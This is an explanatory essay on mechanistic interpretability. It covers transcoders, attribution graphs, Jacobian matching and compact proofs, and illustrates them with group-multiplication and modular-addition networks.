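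*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version of this approach, applied to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models. The method first maps the model to a *replacement model*, a copy with readable units in place of its MLPs. It then maps the replacement model to an *attribution graph*, which shows the steps behind one output on one prompt. Each mapping can add error, as in the chain from network to circuit to algorithm.

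### Replacing the MLPs

In a transformer, the attention heads and MLPs read from a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and add their results to it. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using many more units than the MLP has. These units are called *features*, and a training penalty keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. People can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

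Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

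The replacement model uses these predictions in place of the MLPs' outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was hard because it used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors in early layers can also grow in later ones, because the transcoder was trained only on the original's activations but receives the replacement model's imperfect ones.

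*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7 per cent agreement, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the study's own prompts. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the two numbers don't show which replacement is better. The paper concludes from its result that a poor replacement cannot explain why a certain kind of circuit was absent from the small model. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a replacement can agree with the original on the next token and still lack a step that the original performs.

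### Exact agreement on one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They correct each predicted MLP output by adding its difference from the true output as a constant, called the *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The local replacement model's outputs then exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

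Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.6. An error term of 0.4 brings the total to 5. On another prompt, the MLP outputs 6 and the transcoder predicts 5.1, so with the old error term the total is 5.5 instead of 6. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the local replacement model behaves identically only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The match on that input is also no evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLP well, since a transcoder that always predicted zero would also match, with an error term of 5.

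The attribution graph describes how this local model produces its output. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the error terms, which are called *error nodes*. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to or subtracts from another. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are frozen, these contributions add up to a feature's total input.

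The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the right initial in the right position, and those lead to a feature for the whole answer.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by 20 per cent. They then manually group features with similar roles, and these groups are partly their own choice. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a group labelled "say 'during'" would stand for a different set of features each time.

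### What the graph leaves out

With the attention patterns frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which a head attends to that name because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The same method would miss much of the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, where some heads steer others away from the repeated name.

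Error nodes create another kind of gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where an error came from. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence depends on error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through features. The *completeness score* also gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents open software for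 training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

Both scores measure only the local replacement model. A graph with no error nodes would get perfect scores even if its features computed the MLP outputs differently from the original model.

### Testing the graph on the original

Ameisen and colleagues check for this by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activation, calculate how that changes the MLP outputs it contributes to, insert the altered outputs into the original model, and run the later layers. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for an answer beginning with "DA", as expected from the graph.

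Interventions are almost certain to confirm some of these predictions, because the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed sum when the attention patterns are frozen. If the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether C weakens too.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. This is good evidence that the graphs track something real. But the comparison seems to include both direct and knock-on effects, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict the knock-on effects, which are the uncertain part.

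In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The responses differed much more after further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause the errors in size. If so, that part of the gap comes from how they built the local model, not from the transcoder's features.

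The tests on individual graphs are also fairly easy to pass. The researchers usually change several features at once, check only the direction of the effects, and choose the layer at which the intervention works best. They often have to push a feature well below zero to change the output. Attention also stays frozen in the original model during these tests, an evaluation gap that hides a mechanism gap because the tests can't reveal a mechanism that works by changing where the model attends.

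### A feature that the target lacks

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even when it predicts its training data well. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, calls this informal August 2025 note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of early results at a lab meeting.

Before transcoders, researchers mostly used *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's activations into features at one point in the network. An autoencoder describes what the model represents there, and Olah argues that many other flaws are tolerable if the description is readable and accurate. A transcoder describes a step of computation, so it can produce the right result by a different method from the one the model uses.

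The target layer in the note replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. It can do this exactly with two neurons per number, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Olah trained transcoders on lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoders learned almost exactly these neurons.

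He then made one list appear again and again. This list, *p*, had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

*p* · ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*),

where λ and *b* are numbers set in training. The feature responds to *p* and outputs *p*. Olah calls it a *datapoint feature*. The target treats *p* like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the target did not.

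This happens only if the transcoder's training data contains a repeated point and training rewards having few active features. At *p*, the correct solution needs three active features, one for each 1, while the shortcut needs only the datapoint feature. If *p* makes up 5 per cent of the data, the shortcut saves a tenth of an active feature per example on average. Without a penalty on active features, training would not favour the shortcut. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two conditions.

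The error for the first three numbers is easy to work out by hand. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature outputs *p* times ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2).

| Input | Target | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The match is perfect at *p*. Lowering *x*₁ to 0.9 should change only the first output, but the feature lowers all three because its single activation scales its whole output.

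Random test data would rarely reveal this. The feature is active only if the three numbers add up to more than 2, which requires all of them to be nonzero. Even then, their sum exceeds 2 in only one case in 48. If each number is nonzero a tenth of the time, the feature is active on one random list in 48,000, and on all the others the transcoder's remaining features can give the right answer. Testing on *p* itself doesn't help either, because the mechanism gap shows up only on inputs close to *p* but not equal to it.

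Language models memorise some texts, so a datapoint feature in a real transcoder may be correct. We can't tell from the texts that activate it, since they would look the same whether or not it is correct.

### Comparing slopes

One remedy is to compare how the target and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The table of all these responses is called the *Jacobian*. At *p*, it looks like this for the first three numbers:

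| Input that changes | Effect on the target's outputs | Effect on the datapoint feature's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| *x*₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| *x*₃ | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The outputs at *p* are identical, but six of the nine entries in the Jacobian differ. Olah prefers comparing Jacobians to comparing weights because different weights can implement the same mechanism. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it changes neither the mechanism nor the Jacobian.

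*Jacobian matching* adds a penalty to the transcoder's training equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 here. A language model's Jacobians are too large to compare entry by entry at every training step, so Olah multiplies both by a random list of numbers *v* and compares the results. If each of the three numbers in *v* is randomly 1 or −1, two of the eight possible lists give a squared difference of 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is again 6.

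In the toy model, this penalty almost entirely removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three individual numbers were still slightly off.

A transcoder can lower the penalty without becoming more faithful by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Suppose we keep the datapoint feature and add one feature for each of the three numbers. The feature for *xᵢ* has the activation ReLU(*xᵢ* − 0.999) and subtracts it from the other two outputs. At *p*, each of these features has an activation of 0.001, but together their slopes cancel all six wrong entries, so the penalty is zero. At (0.9, 1, 1), the transcoder outputs about (0.898, 0.899, 0.899), which is no better than before.

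The trick works if the sparsity penalty depends on how strongly features are active, because three activations of 0.001 add almost nothing to the penalty. It would give no advantage if every active feature added the same amount. Olah found that a penalty closer to a simple count of active features made the problem much smaller.

A perfect match between the transcoder and the MLP may not be desirable. If a language model spreads one concept over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones, a side effect of superposition, from other concepts that share the neurons. A transcoder that copied the weak responses would match the MLP more closely but bring back the clutter it was supposed to remove. Olah therefore recommends working towards a better match without expecting a perfect one.

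### Transcoders in real language models

Researchers have also compared Jacobians in trained language models. The usual score is *Jacobian alignment*, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians when each is written as one long list.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, tested transcoders on the same 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had used. Alignment seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had found that larger replacement models agreed more often with the original's top token. The results are not strictly comparable, because Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested single-layer transcoders and Ameisen and colleagues tested mainly cross-layer ones. Still, they suggest that a larger replacement can match the model's outputs more closely even as its mechanisms become less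 like the model's.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that a transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Some of the transcoder's features, which they call *neuron features*, closely matched a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. These features alone reached the same alignment as the full transcoder, while the other features reached only about 0.05.

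The realistic maximum for this score is below 1, so 0.3 is not as low as it sounds. Lindsey and colleagues note that a transcoder can respond in only as many independent directions as it has active features. The Gemma transcoder has about 47 active features per token, while the MLP's output has 2,560 dimensions. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 dimensions, no transcoder with 47 active features could score above 0.14. The real maximum depends on how uneven the MLP's responses are.

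The score can also be the same for a wrong mechanism and an incomplete one. In the absolute-value example, the datapoint feature has an alignment of 0.58 with the target at *p*. A transcoder that contained only the correct feature for *x*₁ would also score 0.58.

The contrast between 0.3 and 0.05 is therefore more informative than either number alone. Neuron features had some advantage, since they made up almost two thirds of all activations at that depth, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

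In a separate test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many features of one had a close match in the other. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 (2 per cent) had a match, and these accounted for 14 per cent of activations. At most sizes, the majority of the matched features were neuron features. Most of the other features therefore depend partly on chance, much like the choice among equally good circuits in the XOR networks.

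They also built a replacement from the MLP's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and correcting their combined output with a trained linear map. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but matched the full model's next-token probabilities more closely. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match those probabilities. Still, it shows that reconstructing a layer more accurately does not necessarily make a better replacement for the whole model.

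*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found a similar split between scores in a model with seven billion parameters. The replacement disagreed with the target on the most probable token only 9 to 14 per cent of the time. The study also tested models that mixed layers from the replacement and the target. When the replacement was trained without a term called the bridging loss, its hidden states stayed numerically close to the target's, but the mixed models' output probabilities moved much further from the target's. Small errors in hidden states can change the output a great deal if later layers are sensitive to them.

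Transcoders can still help us read a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. They found one in the transcoder for 76 per cent of the phrases, but almost none among the neurons. They are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units. Their Jacobian comparison covers only very small changes, and the barely active features in the toy example show that two mechanisms can respond alike to very small changes but differently to larger ones.

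### Shortcuts across layers

An ordinary transcoder must predict each layer's output separately, which limits how far its steps can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting, where two algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because a feature in an early layer can directly supply part of a later layer's output.

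Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other from layer to layer. The shorter graph omits this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

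*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network that computes a Boolean function in several known steps. The cross-layer transcoder can represent those steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same result.

The sparsity penalty used in circuit tracing encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. Suppose the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful transcoder uses two features. If each has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 2. A single early feature that writes both B and C has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty, and the graph shows A leading directly to C. An early feature can't always do this, because C may depend on B in a way that is hard to predict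 from A.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found indirect signs that two open cross-layer transcoders compute differently from the models they replace. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

### Why use an imperfect replacement?

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses about the original model. A researcher has to choose which of millions of possible interactions to test, and a graph that is often right can save a great deal of work. A failed test only loses the researcher some time, while a conclusion confirmed by intervening on the original model no longer depends entirely on the replacement. The team's interventions supported many of the mechanisms they proposed this way, including some for planning ahead and for refusing requests.

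This defence is convincing for positive claims, provided that the intervention could have failed. In the absolute-value example, the target has no datapoint feature, but a researcher could seem to confirm one by subtracting (1, 1, 1) from the target's output at *p*. This sets the output to zero and stops whatever later layers did with it. The intervention tests what later layers do with the output, not how the target produced it. Changing *x*₁ alone and checking whether the other outputs change would expose the error.

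The defence is weaker for claims that a model does *not* use something. In the earlier example, an auditor wanted to show that a loan-screening model ignores the applicant's postcode. An attribution graph without a postcode feature would give the auditor no hypothesis to test. It would also be poor evidence that the model ignores the postcode, because the postcode could still affect the decision through an error node or by changing where the model attends.

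## Rival explanations of the same network, judged by proof

Two teams published conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network, each supported by experiments. A third team then compared the explanations by how much each one helped them prove about the network.

### Combining shuffles

The networks learned to multiply the elements of a *group*, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and in a longer chain it doesn't matter which neighbours you combine first. The six ways to shuffle three cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order of the swaps matters.

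Most of the experiments used the 120 shuffles of five cards, a group called S₅. The network receives two shuffles, for 14,400 possible inputs, and outputs the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Each hidden neuron looks up one number for the first shuffle and one for the second, adds them, and applies ReLU. The result raises or lowers the logits of the 120 possible answers. The trained networks were almost always right, so the dispute was only about how they did it.

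### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that the networks use *representations*, which assign a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries to get the answer's logit. The sum is largest for the right answer because its inverse matrix cancels the product of the two input matrices.

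Rotations show why this works. The diagonal entries of a 2×2 rotation matrix with angle θ add up to 2 cos θ. Turning by 90 degrees and then by 180 gives 270. Subtracting the answer "270" leaves an angle of 0, so the logit is 2. Subtracting "180" leaves 90 degrees and a logit of 0, and subtracting "90" leaves 180 degrees and a logit of −2.

In the main S₅ network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did no harm. These were the sign representation, which is 1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, and the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the product of the standard matrices from the hidden activations, the network's loss (its error score in training) rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. But that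 product made up only about 11 per cent of the variation in the neurons concerned, and they did not specify how neurons with a ReLU could multiply matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the bottom card in place. Its *cosets* are blocks of the same size that together cover the whole group. In this example, each block contains the 24 shuffles that send the bottom card to a particular position. Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's number for a shuffle usually depends only on which block the shuffle is in.

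One of their examples, put in terms of cards, is a neuron that checks whether the two shuffles together bring the bottom card to the top. It adds one number from each row:

| Position | 1 (top) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle sends the bottom card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card here to the top | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both shuffles involve the same position, the sum is zero and the bottom card ends up on top. If the positions differ, the sum is positive or negative. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, so a positive output rules out "bottom card to the top", but an output of zero doesn't confirm it. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative sums. With a check like this for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final position, the network can identify the right answer.

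More than 99 per cent of the neurons fitted the coset pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing those that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S₅ networks. Stander and colleagues also tested clear predictions from their account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would let a single neuron detect both positive and negative sums, lowered the loss.

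They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They argued that neurons organised by cosets would also produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had reported.

### The structure both had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts were partly right. (This is a different team from the one that studied Alpaca.) The matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space, where the networks had learned five evenly spaced points, the four-dimensional equivalent of a tetrahedron's corners. Each shuffle's matrix rearranges these points just as the shuffle rearranges the cards.

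For each shuffle, a neuron's number measures how far along a fixed direction one of the five points lands. The point can land in only five places, so the number takes at most five values, which produces the cosets. The weights also look like a representation because matrices move the points. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

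In the new account, each of the 25 combinations of starting and final position has its own neuron, or group of neurons acting as one. When the neuron in the table is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that sends the bottom card to the top, and raises all the others by a quarter as much. No neuron lowers the right answer's logit, because a neuron is inactive when the shuffles make the move it checks. A wrong answer puts at least two cards in the wrong place. The sums for the five moves it makes add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive, and the neuron for that move lowers the answer's logit.

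With the numbers in the table, the right answer gets a logit of 10 and the best wrong answer gets 7.5. This holds for all 14,400 inputs, because the shuffles only change which neurons have which activations.

The account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

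### From explanation to proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using *compact proofs*, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it is impossible for a language model. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee, a proof that needs less computation, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

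For the shuffling networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. In the new account the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Use the weights to calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
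4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference could make up. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

In the card example, the margin is 2.5. If no logit can be off by more than 1, the right answer still leads by at least 0.5, and the input counts. If logits could be off by 1.5, the lead might disappear, so the input doesn't count even if the real network gets it right. If the explanation is false, the idealised network differs too much from the real one and the bound falls, so the guarantee still holds.

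The cost of checking every input grows with the cube of the number of group elements, while the cost of the compact proof grows with the square. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and obtained these averages:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
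| New explanation, the 55 networks it seems to fit | 91.7% | not reported separately |

Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues report no separate figure for the representation explanation, but say they could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. The representation explanation does not account for the ReLU step, so it provides little that a proof can use.

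The bounds averaged 50.4 per cent, but most were close to either 100 per cent or zero. The researchers found that 45 networks departed from the new explanation. In some, the direction for measuring the points differed between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 combinations had no neuron. The remaining 55 networks averaged 91.7 per cent, which accounts for all of the 50.4 per cent, so the 45 contributed almost nothing. The 91.7 per cent figure makes the explanation look somewhat better than it is, though, because the researchers looked for departures after seeing which proofs had failed.

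### What a low bound means

All 100 networks showed the coset pattern, yet the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The explanation is correct but incomplete. It doesn't fix the values for the different cosets or specify exactly how each neuron affects the 120 answers, and it omits the network's bias terms. A proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Here, the idealised networks had a positive margin, but their possible difference from the real network was far larger than that margin.

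A low bound can also come from a poor proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset explanation may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement.

Gross and colleagues show how much the proof can matter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. An increase of 1 in a number raises its share of attention about 3.4 times relative to the others. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths:

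| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation without one mathematical trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs use the same explanation of the same target and need about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice as much as the other. They differ in how they bound sums whose two parts depend on a shared quantity. The weaker proof takes the worst case of each part separately, which may assume two different values for that quantity at once, and this is impossible. The stronger proof removes most of this error by first separating out whatever depends only on the shared quantity. Much of the gap in the weaker proof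 is therefore an evaluation gap.

The quality of the explanation mattered too. Some proofs treated attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. This approximation is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds tended to be higher where it was more accurate, even among proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, its accuracy accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

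A high bound is better evidence than a low one. To get a bound near 100 per cent with less computation than checking everything, the proof has to rely on structure that the network really has. Successful interventions, by contrast, can be weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Success therefore did little to confirm the explanation, although a failed intervention would have counted strongly against it.

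Even a perfect bound on accuracy covers only the answers the network gets right. If a network were right on 60 per cent of inputs, explaining its mistakes could not raise the guarantee above 60 per cent. Gross and colleagues note that the same form of proof works for other scores, so a researcher who wants to explain mistakes can choose a score that takes them into account.

### Errors that pile up

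The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small parts of a network's computation that no explanation covers. In their transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that all the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

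The same thing happens from layer to layer. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds up to 0.1 of its own. The worst-case error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. In a real network many of these errors would probably cancel out, but we can't assume that in a proof without a reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with weaker ones about what typically happens, which would give up part of a proof's appeal.

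Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe that would, in principle, turn a *crosscoder* for any model into a proof. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but uses one shared list of features to describe a model's activations at many layers. The recipe tracks the possible error from layer to layer, as in the example above. With current crosscoders, the error grows too large to guarantee anything about a full model, but the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer.

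Part of that error comes from interactions between features. An MLP neuron's response to two features together generally differs from the sum of its responses to each alone, so a proof that treats features one at a time has to allow for the difference. The simplest version of the recipe keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied, on average, only 30 per cent of a neuron's total input from features.

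The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features' contributions. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoders still reconstructed the activations almost as well. In a test on the model's second layer, the researchers removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron. A crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one.

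The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the language model, so it makes the explanation easier to use in a proof without simplifying the model. A strong enough penalty makes the explanation worse. With a penalty five times as strong, the full crosscoder recovered only half as much of the second layer's performance as an ordinary crosscoder did.

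## When two networks have the same explanation

The two explanations of the shuffling networks looked incompatible but described the same computation. Conversely, two networks can give the same answers and store their inputs in the same way, but combine those inputs by different methods. Whether one explanation can serve for both networks depends on what counts as the same explanation.

### Clock and pizza

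Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that a standard transformer does this with a method now called the *clock* algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with constant attention, which always draws equally on both numbers, uses a different method they named *pizza*.

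Both methods place the numbers evenly around a circle. On a clock face with 0 in place of 12, neighbouring hours are 30 degrees apart. The clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 degrees and 90 degrees to get 390, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which it can do with attention.

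The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. This takes an average and some absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. But when the midpoint is near the centre, where the lines meet, the answer is hard to determine.

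| Sum | Answer | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |

If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* these logits:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance in the table. It makes the network less confident about some sums but doesn't change which answer has the highest logit, unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the midpoints for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both at the centre, although the answers are 10 and 0.

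With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that all earlier studies of the task had reported separate circuits for different circles.

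### How the researchers told them apart

Both networks were always right, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish them by their answers. One of their measures compares how a logit responds to small changes in the stored position of each of the two numbers. In the pizza algorithm only the average of the positions matters, so moving either one has the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The measure is 100 per cent when the two responses always point the same way. It was 99 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33 per cent for the standard one.

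Another measure, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the logits of the right answers. It is near 0 if the distance between the two numbers largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts, and near 1 if the distance has no effect. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The pizza network then got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the numbers were certain distances apart, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91 per cent and the standard network 100 per cent.

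This is strong evidence that the two networks work differently, partly because the measures test different consequences of the two methods. A single good fit would have been less convincing, because when the pizza network had only one circle left, the clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in its logits, compared with 99 per cent for the pizza formula.

Many other networks fit neither description neatly. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention a network kept and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. But they suspect that some networks near the switch use some of their circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in their main experiments stored the numbers in circles at all. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent.

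"Pizza" also refers to a family of methods rather than an exact list of steps. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) appears whenever a network adds the two positions symmetrically, so they define pizza by its pattern of logits. Real networks compute the answer from the midpoint in a more complicated way than the simplest version of the algorithm does.

### From the same outputs to the same steps

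The loosest criterion is that two networks have the same explanation if they give the same outputs. Comparing only their answers wrongly groups the clock and pizza networks together. Comparing their logits separates them, but it would also separate two clock networks if one were slightly more confident than the other.

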